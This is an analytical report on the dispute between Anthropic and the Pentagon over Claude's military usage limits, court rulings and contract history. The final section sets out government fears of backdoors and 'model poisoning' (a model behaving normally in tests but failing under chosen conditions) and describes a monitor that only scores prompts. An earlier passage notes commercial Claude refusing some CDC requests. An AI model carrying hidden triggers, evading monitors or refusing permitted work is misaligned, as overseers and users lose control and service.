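The strategy also assumes that the United States will use its power as a democracy should. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, called Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and objected that he warns of AI's terrible power while handing it to "the world's most lethal military machine". Amodei has acknowledged that safeguards against the abuse of power are already eroding in some democracies. His two bans are meant to guard against such abuse, but contract terms would do little to restrain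 a government willing to break the law.

### Could any company say the same?

A company that cared only about profit could also say that AI is inevitable and that it would be the most responsible company to build it. Tegmark described a camp within the AI safety community that considers superintelligence inevitable and concludes that its own group should build it. If several companies reason this way, each can speed up and blame the others.

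One supplier may really be safer than another, but careless companies can make the same argument, so it can't show which supplier is safer. Anthropic therefore has to point to things it does that a typical rival would not, such as refusing valuable business. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he did not say there what evidence would change his mind, which makes that promise hard to test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but doesn't really argue for it.

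Amodei's evidence for influence is also thin. He runs the company, and his story about recruits concerns competition for staff, where a rival loses people if it ignores a popular practice. In military contracting, a supplier that accepts fewer limits may win the business, so competition can weaken standards. The U.S. District Court found that at the February meeting Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them, so Anthropic's example had not yet led those vendors to do so.

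Anthropic also did not try to influence how the military conducted particular operations. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. Its influence therefore had to come through contract terms, technical advice and the model itself. The model may be the most promising of these, because a carefully trained one could make fewer dangerous mistakes even if officials ignored everything the company told them. Outsiders would need to compare Claude with its rivals on the same military tasks to confirm this, and much of that work is classified.

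## The argument that a supplier may not limit lawful military use

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's AI work, don't think a supplier should use contract terms to influence the military at all. They say officials who answer to voters should decide how the military uses its tools, within the limits the law already sets. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, made the same case in court.

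People who make this argument think a supplier is wrong to impose even a sensible limit on lawful military use, so they don't need to show that Anthropic's two bans are unwise.

### Hegseth's memorandum

Hegseth set out the policy on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026). He wanted an "AI-first" military, and he told officials to get the newest models to the troops within 30 days of their public release. He accepted that some models might not behave as intended, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

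Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

The memorandum does not name Anthropic. Michael had already been asking Anthropic and other suppliers to drop their restrictions, and Hegseth now made that demand a standing rule. After that, any official who let Anthropic keep its two bans would have violated a written order.

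### Who answers for the use of force

Michael defended the policy in February, during the talks. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He said it was "not democratic" to let one company dictate policies that go beyond what Congress has passed. He supported safeguards on military AI but wanted them "tuned for military applications".

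When a military operation goes badly wrong, voters can remove the president, Congress can withhold money, and a military court can try the people who gave unlawful orders, but voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He accepts part of this argument, since he has said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that he never objected to a particular operation. But a company that bans a whole category of use is making a decision about many operations in advance.

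The argument also applies to any use a supplier chooses to forbid. If Anthropic can rule out a kind of surveillance because it thinks the law is too weak, another supplier can rule out helping an ally whose cause its owner dislikes. People who admire Anthropic's two bans might like another supplier's much less.

AFPI adds that the military comes to depend on its suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't profit from building its product into military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objected that Anthropic markets itself as indispensable to the country's future but wants to decide when the country may use its technology for defense. Once officers have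 built their plans around a tool, they can't easily replace it, so a limit that seemed harmless when they signed the contract can give the supplier power over them later.

### Why Michael gave up on exceptions

Michael also had a practical complaint. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found "25 pages of terms and conditions" in Anthropic's contract. He said that one of them barred the military from using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes, and that such a contract would suit a car insurer better than the Pentagon.

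Over three months of talks, Michael tested the terms against imagined emergencies. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night, too many for people to stop, but an AI system could destroy them with a laser. Anthropic agreed to an exception. Michael decided that he couldn't list every exception a department of three million people might need. He also said he couldn't predict what the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, according to SecurityWeek.

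This is a good argument against 25 pages of rules but a weaker one against the two bans, because Anthropic offered in the same negotiations to drop nearly everything else. The drone attack also gives Michael's argument little support, since a laser that destroys unmanned drones kills nobody. A harder case would be an automatic defense system that might hit a piloted aircraft. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare could then stop the military from defending itself lawfully, and the two sides would have to agree on an exception beforehand or argue about it in a crisis.

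Michael called the two bans "red herrings" and thought Anthropic stressed them because they made the administration look bad. He said mass surveillance was "not our business", since the Pentagon is not the FBI. He was open about wanting autonomous weapons. Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield based partly in space, might have 90 seconds to tell a warhead from a decoy and shoot it down. He said that was too little time to rely on people. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks.

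### Regulatory capture and "woke AI"

Other officials made different charges against Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was accusing Anthropic of frightening people about AI to get regulations that benefited the company. Amodei published a reply that month to what he called "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. Sacks's charge is about lobbying, and it could be true even if suppliers were free to limit how the military uses their products.

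The charge that Anthropic is "woke" concerns political bias in what a model writes. Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government in July 2025. Hegseth attacked "woke AI" in January when he announced that the Pentagon would use Grok, xAI's model, and Semafor reported that he meant Anthropic. In his memorandum, Hegseth rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" in one sentence and usage restrictions in the next. He was right to separate them, because a supplier can ban or allow its model's use in autonomous weapons whether or not the model is politically biased.

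The charges also have different implications for Anthropic's sincerity. If Sacks is right, Anthropic talks about safety for commercial gain, which is close to safety-washing. Hegseth and Michael, however, object to the restrictions because they see them as real. Their complaint is some evidence that the restrictions mattered, particularly since they have no wish to flatter the company.

The argument doesn't show why Anthropic kept the bans. Michael suspected a commercial motive and accused the company of leaking the talks to the press to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who dislike Trump. Even if he was right about the leaks, Anthropic could have held to a real limit and also wanted the publicity.

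### Refusing to buy and punishing the seller

AFPI filed the only friend-of-the-court brief (an outsider's argument to the judges) supporting the government in Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case. The docket published by Clearinghouse lists fifteen groups and individuals who filed for Anthropic, including a group of 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and former defense secretary Leon Panetta.

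A group of former senior national security officials answered the argument about a private veto in a passage published by the Society for the Rule of Law. They wrote that Anthropic may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, and that the Pentagon may refuse to contract with Anthropic if it prefers a different product. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to The Daily Beast.

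Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business, so the disagreement is over whether it may sell Claude for some purposes and withhold it for others. Software companies often set such limits in their licenses. Four trade associations wrote in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the government has relied on commercial contracting practices for decades. Trump had accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The associations described the conflict as an ordinary dispute over contract terms, and warned that technology companies might stop selling to the government if such a dispute could lead to a finding that they threaten national security.

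AFPI could reply that the Pentagon can't simply stop using software it depends on. Trump gave it six months to phase out Claude, and the military went on using the model in the war with Iran, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the Pentagon could reduce that dependence. It had agreements with four AI companies, and Hegseth's memorandum told program managers to build systems whose parts they could replace quickly. It could also require suppliers to give long notice before withdrawing a product.

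Someone who agrees with Hegseth about who should control the military can still think he went too far. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), joined by the policy writer Dean Ball, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others. The brief said the Pentagon's power over supply chain risks "deserves serious respect" and asked the court to preserve it. But the brief argued that Congress had required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures before excluding a supplier, and that the record did not show the Pentagon had met the law's requirements. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. The digital rights group EFF argued that the First Amendment doesn't let the government force a company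 to rewrite its code.

Democratic accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, but it doesn't by itself justify punishing the company for offering them. The two courts disagreed on whether the law allowed the punishment.

Retired senior officers and former service secretaries (the civilian heads of the armed services) also filed in support of Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. The officers' support matters because they had helped lead the forces that the designation was meant to protect. The employees were helping a competitor, though they may have feared that the government would treat their own companies the same way. Neither group had to agree with the two bans to think that the government shouldn't blacklist a company over them.

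### Laws older than the technology

Michael said the country already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaign for privacy, disagreed in the brief filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before they can demand certain data from communications companies. But the law doesn't cover data brokers, so an agency can buy information that it would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only the agency's own approval to search that data.

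The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needed a warrant to get seven days of a person's phone location records. The agency called that decision "narrow" and said it did not address purchases of data. The ACLU and CDT are committed opponents of this kind of surveillance, but much of their evidence comes from the government's own documents.

They also pointed out that government lawyers can decide in secret what is lawful. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States, under a law that covered records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The public did not know that the government had stretched "relevant" that far until Edward Snowden revealed the program. When people sue over secret surveillance, the government argues that they can't show it spied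 on them, or that the case would expose state secrets.

This is a serious problem for Michael's argument, because voters can't hold officials to account for a program they don't know exists. This doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude this way. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that "seems unlikely", given the restrictions in US law. But a contract can also bind later officials, who may have different plans.

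Anthropic's own ban may not cover some surveillance that worries the ACLU and CDT. The two groups cited press reports that the company did not object to using Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That information can include Americans' communications with foreigners whom the government is watching.

For autonomous weapons, Michael relied on the Pentagon's own regulations. The main one is a directive from 2012, which the Pentagon can revise without asking Congress. In his memorandum, Hegseth also told Michael's office to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements that don't come from statutes. He did not mention the weapons directive there, but an "any lawful use" clause would let the Pentagon loosen some of its own limits and then use Claude under the looser ones.

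Some human rights groups thought neither side's limits were enough. In a brief supporting neither party in the California case, four organizations argued that Anthropic's weapons ban overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026).

### Waiting for Congress

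Michael and Amodei both say that Congress should make the rules. Amodei argued this in an interview the day after the ban (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). They disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. Michael thinks the military should be free to do anything the law allows. Amodei told CBS News that the law had not caught up with AI, and that for now "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line".

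Anthropic's knowledge of the technology is a good reason for Congress to consult the company, but it doesn't give Anthropic the right to make policy for the country. Still, when Anthropic refuses a use, the Pentagon can turn to another model or do without one. If only one company had a capable model, its refusal would be close to a veto, and AFPI's argument would be much stronger.

A contract is also a poor substitute for a law, which could bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. A contract covers only one supplier, the public usually can't read it, and the company can give up its limits in the next negotiation.

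Congress can also question officials about how they treat suppliers. At a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and Navy veteran, asked Michael why the Pentagon had called Anthropic a national security risk while American troops were using Claude, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision*. Kelly complained that the department's leaders attach labels to anyone who questions them.

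## What the agreements of 2024 and 2025 allowed

When Hegseth and Michael objected to Anthropic's limits, the company had been loosening them for government customers since 2024. Its 2023 rules would have prohibited most of the work the Pentagon later wanted from Claude.

### The rules in 2023

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, barred customers from using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". It also barred businesses from using Claude for "battlefield management applications", which it listed with facial recognition and predictive policing as ways of tracking or targeting people. American police could use Claude for office work, such as summarizing documents, and to help find missing persons, but for little else. The policy made no exception for armies or intelligence agencies.

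The usage policy set rules for customers, and Anthropic did not promise to keep them in place. The policy also listed dozens of banned uses without marking any as more important than the others, so it doesn't show whether the company later gave up limits it had once considered essential.

In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California lawsuit, Anthropic wrote that in 2023 it began building the partnerships and seeking the approvals it needed to support US government operations. It did not say whether it had military customers in mind that early.

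### The exceptions of 2024

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6, let the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adjusted the restrictions to each customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic could therefore loosen its rules for one agency without changing them for everyone else. The decision was Anthropic's alone, and it only had to judge the contract's limits and other safeguards adequate to contain the possible harm.

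Anthropic also reworded its ban on weapons. Customers still could not produce, modify, design, market or distribute them, but the new wording left out "utilize". The change may not have meant much, because the new policy still banned battlefield management and helping with any act of violence against people, and Anthropic wrote that month that its restrictions on "the design or use of weapons" remained.

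Anthropic summarized the main changes in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024). It said that police in more countries could now use Claude for office work, and that nobody could use it to pick out material for a government to censor. It did not mention the new wording on weapons or the clause on government contracts.

Anthropic announced the first exceptions in June. It made its models Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, the part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) for government work. Selected agencies could use the models for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

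The exception applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, the level in the Responsible Scaling Policy for models that Anthropic did not think needed its stronger protections against catastrophic misuse.

Anthropic's support page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* explained how the company chose agencies. Anthropic considered whether the model suited the task, what the law allowed the agency to do, and what safeguards existed against misuse and mistakes. It also considered whether the agency was willing to keep talking with Anthropic and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency was under. These criteria are reasonable for an intelligence agency, but they are too broad for an outsider to predict which agencies would meet them.

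### Palantir and Amazon in November 2024

The deal that critics attacked in November 2024 put Claude on a classified network. Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Amazon supplied the cloud and SageMaker, a service for running AI models. Palantir supplied its AI Platform, the software through which officials would use Claude, and a hosting environment accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers data classified up to secret.

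Anthropic and Palantir announced that agencies would use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns and speed up document review. Claude would also help officials make "more informed decisions in time-sensitive situations", while leaving the decisions to them. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that an American insurer had used 78 AI agents to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours, and that the government would now get the same advantage.

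The companies did not list any uses they would forbid. Their announcement made the work sound like office work, but a "time-sensitive" decision could be about a visa application or an air strike.

The deal also determined who agreed to Anthropic's limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had accepted the usage policy. An officer who used Claude through Palantir's software was therefore using it under a contract between two companies. In its complaint, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon itself had previously agreed to the two bans. Anthropic also wrote that it signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office only in 2025.

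Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. This early start helps explain why the Pentagon came to depend on Claude, and why the terms of this deal mattered more than those of a typical software license.

### Claude Gov

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners in March 2025. Anthropic announced the models that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) and restricted them to customers who work in classified environments. It built the models using feedback from those customers. They are better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, interpreting cybersecurity data, and working in languages important to national security. They also "refuse less" when handling classified information.

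Anthropic suggested using its models for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. The first two go well beyond the foreign intelligence analysis it had allowed a year earlier.

A model can refuse a request that the contract allows, because Anthropic trains its commercial models to turn down requests that look dangerous. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later brought up the incident repeatedly in the California case. The U.S. District Court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

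According to the complaint, Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations and threat analysis. A model that refused to read a captured bomb-making manual, for example, would hinder an intelligence analyst.

Anthropic said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. But a model that refuses less stops fewer harmful requests by itself, so the limits in the contract matter more.

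### Security approvals

The government approved Anthropic and its products separately. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets it support classified projects.

In June 2025, officials also authorized Claude at the High level of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which the government checks the security of cloud services. High is the program's strictest level for unclassified data. Claude qualified for Impact Levels 4 and 5 at the same time. These authorizations did not cover classified data, for which the military relied on systems such as Palantir's.

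These approvals are weak evidence that Claude gives sound military advice, because officials were checking whether the company and its cloud service could protect sensitive information. But they do count against the Pentagon's later claim that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, since the agency that vetted the company cleared it while the two bans were in force. The court also found that the Pentagon had not seen the restrictions as a security risk at the time.

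### The July 2025 agreement

In July 2025 Anthropic signed what the Pentagon calls a prototype other transaction agreement. This is a flexible kind of contract for developing prototypes, and it is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic described three tasks:

- It would find out where advanced AI could help the Pentagon most, then build working prototypes and fine-tune them on Pentagon data.
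- It would help defense experts anticipate and reduce hostile uses of AI.
- It would exchange technical findings, performance data and feedback with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself instead of just answering questions. The office also said it was giving staff access to AI models inside existing platforms, including the Maven Smart System, but it did not name the models.

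The work began slowly. Anthropic says it first looked for ways that Claude and the company's staff could be useful, and that the Pentagon told it Claude was the best option for some of its proposals.

The $200 million that news reports often gave as the value of this contract was a ceiling. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists that figure and the $1,999,998, about 1% of it, that the Pentagon obligated when it made the award. To obligate money is to commit legally to spending it, though the payment can come later. The Pentagon obligated the same amount to Google that day, so the small sum was not a judgment on Anthropic.

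HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, also lists a total of about $2 million obligated. The entry dates from August 2025, so it would not include any money the Pentagon committed later. It lists the agreement's term as July 15, 2025, to July 14, 2027, which matches Anthropic's description of a two-year deal, but the Pentagon's notice listed an estimated completion date of July 2026.

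Neither record shows how much Anthropic received. It may have been more than $2 million, because the Pentagon later added work to these agreements. But the $200 million can't be counted as revenue that Anthropic earned, or as revenue that it certainly lost when the relationship broke down. An argument that money drove the company's defense work would have to rest on sales of Claude through Palantir and Amazon, or on the larger contracts that a successful prototype might bring.

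Anthropic was also expanding its work with the Energy Department's laboratories. The week before the Pentagon award, it announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff. Anthropic said this would help research on "nuclear deterrence, energy security, and materials science". It still banned the use of Claude to design weapons, and it did not explain in its announcement of the Pentagon award how it distinguished deterrence research from weapons design.

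### What the released contracts add

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of documents, including the July 2025 agreements and later amendments, and reported on them in September 2026. The agreements' stated purpose was to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". This wording covers almost anything a military does, from ordering spare parts to choosing targets.

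All four agreements contain a provision on sharing information. The Pentagon and the companies could exchange briefings and strategic advice, and the Pentagon could give the companies datasets for testing their models on military tasks. The companies would tell the Pentagon how well their models performed, how people were using them, and what the technology might be able to do next. The risk forecasts that Heidy Khlaaf criticized were meant to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise" from new models.

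Anthropic had already mentioned the exchange of technical information and its own "advanced risk forecasting capabilities" when it announced the agreement in July 2025. The released pages add detail about a partnership whose outline was public, so they are better evidence that Anthropic worked closely with the military than that it hid the work.

Most of what The Intercept quoted comes from language common to all four agreements or from the other companies' documents, not from terms specific to Anthropic. Google, for example, was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to hold seminars on "responsible AI".

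The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one version of OpenAI's contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft and it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, took that back within hours, and later said it was not the final version. The clause is not evidence of what Anthropic's contract contained, although Anthropic had advertised Claude Gov as refusing less.

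The confusion makes it harder to rely on Anthropic's papers. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the Pentagon had not marked any of the released pages as drafts. If it released one draft by mistake, it could have released others.

A bigger problem is that the government redacted the later amendments, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept was also still waiting for papers on the use of the other companies' models on classified networks. It did not quote any usage limits from Anthropic's agreement, so the California court's findings remain the best public evidence of what the Pentagon was allowed to do with Claude.

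### Claude for one dollar

On August 12, 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. The offer lasted a year and included technical support, according to Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025). FedScoop called it the latest in a series of such deals between AI companies and the government and reported that approval for Congress and the courts was still pending.

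Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) both named Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government as the products in this offer, although the California ruling describes it as an agreement to deliver Claude Gov. Claude for Government is a separate product for sensitive but unclassified work. The offer therefore did not give civilian offices the military's less restricted models.

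Anthropic could not make money at that price. It could hope that agencies would pay for Claude after the year ended, or that the offer would earn some goodwill in Washington. Within about five weeks, senior officials were complaining to a reporter that the company wouldn't let federal law enforcement agencies use Claude as they wished.

### Surveillance for the FBI, Secret Service and immigration enforcement

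Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement who wanted an exception to its policy for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude because those agencies conduct surveillance, which the policy banned.

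The refusals caused trouble for the contractors. In some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work, so they couldn't simply switch to a competitor.

Albergotti's two sources, both anonymous senior officials, suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons and complained that its terms were vague. Anthropic declined to comment. Albergotti noted that Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance". OpenAI, by comparison, banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that authorized monitoring was acceptable.

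The complaint about vague terms was fair, since an agency could not tell in advance which uses Anthropic would allow. The political charge was weaker, because Anthropic had banned most police uses since at least September 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and Albergotti wrote that its position had "long been in effect". An old rule can still be enforced unfairly, but Albergotti reported no case in which Anthropic had allowed another agency to do what it refused here.

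He was skeptical of the company's approach. An agency that buys Microsoft Office, he wrote, doesn't have to worry whether it uses Excel to track weapons or pencils. He thought Claude's performance was protecting Anthropic for now, but that the company's politics could eventually hurt its government business. Others saw a benefit to its image. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* described a company trying to present itself as the industry's "Good Guy" and noted that it had also supported an AI safety bill in California.

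This episode is better evidence of commitment than the survival of the two bans, because customers asked for something and Anthropic refused. It refused before its dispute with the Pentagon became public, and soon after trying to win the same government's business with a nearly free product. Nobody has published how much revenue this cost, so the refusals don't show that Anthropic would accept a large loss.

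Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers became stricter that month. Anthropic (2025) added a section on malicious attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure to the policy that took effect on September 15. According to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, the company also named specific weapons in its ban, including nuclear, chemical and biological ones.

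### What the Pentagon could do by January 2026

The full policy for Pentagon work is not public. The table combines the court's findings with what Anthropic and Albergotti reported.

| Use | Rule for Pentagon work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of foreign intelligence | Allowed | U.S. District Court |
| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed | U.S. District Court |
| Certain kinds of intelligence collection | Allowed, but the court did not specify which kinds | U.S. District Court |
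| Lethal autonomous warfare | Banned | U.S. District Court |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned | U.S. District Court |
| Making weapons | Banned in September 2025; unclear by January 2026 | Albergotti |
| Disinformation campaigns and censorship | Banned on Anthropic's public support page in late 2025; unclear by January 2026 | Anthropic |

The Pentagon also faced other restrictions, most of which Anthropic was still offering to drop in the negotiations that began that fall. Michael said one of the terms he found in August 2025 barred the military from using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. If he was right, Anthropic allowed Claude to support military operations in general but excluded strike planning, one of the most obvious kinds of support.

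Of the uses allowed, offensive cyber operations are the most troubling for anyone judging Anthropic's honesty. In late 2025, its support page still gave foreign intelligence analysis as the example of what Anthropic might allow a government customer to do. According to the page, all other restrictions remained, including the ban on "malicious cyber operations". Yet by January, the Pentagon's version of the policy permitted offensive cyber operations.

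A reader of the page would have believed that the military could not use Claude to attack computer systems. There are innocent explanations for the discrepancy. Anthropic may not consider a lawful military operation "malicious", or it may have changed the Pentagon's terms in the last weeks of the year. Amodei mentioned cyber operations in his public statement of February 2026, and the complaint in March referred specifically to offensive ones. By then the dispute was public, and Anthropic had a reason to show how much it had allowed.

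In its complaint, Anthropic wrote that its policy "has always prohibited" lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That is a fair reading of the 2023 rules, which named neither use but covered both by banning the use of any weapon and the covert tracking of anyone. Anthropic gradually narrowed those bans for the Pentagon. Its critics can truthfully say that it once forbade far more, even though it never allowed these two uses.

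## What Claude was used for, and what Anthropic could see or stop

Anthropic wrote its two bans into the terms for Pentagon work, but it could not watch the work because the military or a contractor ran the model on networks closed to Anthropic's staff. The company therefore had little power to stop an officer who broke the rules or to sabotage a military operation, which the Pentagon said it feared after the break.

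### Which protections remain in Claude Gov

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has only part of the protection that the commercial version gets from training, live safeguards and the usage policy.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document called a constitution. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer, said this teaches the model principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The D.C. Circuit quoted him in its September opinion and noted that Anthropic has also completely disabled some tasks, such as making nuclear or biological weapons. Claude Gov refuses less than the commercial models when it handles classified material, so Anthropic must have relaxed some of this training. The remaining training is part of the model wherever it is deployed, and it is the only safeguard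 that can still change what Claude does on a classified network.

The live safeguards are much weaker in Claude Gov, which has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block a request or alter an answer. The scores might help the Pentagon supervise its own staff, but Anthropic can't see them.

That leaves the usage policy, which for Pentagon work is only a contract. Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, and when the court described the arrangement, it did not mention any right for Anthropic to audit how the military uses the model.

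Anthropic would therefore have to learn of a violation from someone else, such as a contractor, an official or a journalist. It could then complain, sue over the contract, or decline to supply the next model, but only after the violation had happened. A lawsuit over a classified operation would also be hard to win without access to the evidence.

Amodei told CBS that Anthropic was on board with 98% or 99% of the military's use cases, according to Fortune (2026). He couldn't see what the military did with Claude, so he can only have meant the kinds of use that officials had described to him. The percentage also doesn't show how much the remaining cases matter, since an entire autonomous weapons program could count as one use case out of a hundred.

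### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon, also wrote the Pentagon's assessment of the risk the company posed. In a four-page memo dated March 2, 2026, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company felt someone had crossed its red lines. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways into a system). He also warned of "drift", the model getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

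If Michael had been right, the danger would have been serious. Officers who relied on Claude to sort incoming reports could have lost access to it in the middle of a battle because an executive in San Francisco disapproved.

Anthropic answered with declarations from Kaplan and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said that Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, the model can't change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down.

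Anthropic also can't send out an update to a model the Pentagon is using. It has to train a complete replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Before approving a new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and try it on prompts that resemble real tasks. They compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback.

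The government's position changed within weeks. In a March 17 declaration, Michael wrote that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the time both sides asked the court for a final ruling, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and the court took this as a concession that the fear was "entirely unfounded". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

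The timing also makes it doubtful that this fear caused the break. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the model being insecure or open to tampering. The Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael emailed Anthropic on March 4, two days after he wrote the memorandum, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which he is unlikely to have wanted if he expected the company to sabotage the military.

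The government's remaining, narrower worry was what its lawyers called "model poisoning". A supplier could train a new model to behave normally in tests but fail under conditions the supplier had chosen. Testers can try only a small share of the prompts a model might receive, so they could miss a well-hidden fault. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might still be unpredictable.

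Rao and Katsas later formed the majority that ruled against Anthropic. The company had told them it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". Their point about dependence is fair, because a military that wants the best available model has to keep going back to the company that trains it.

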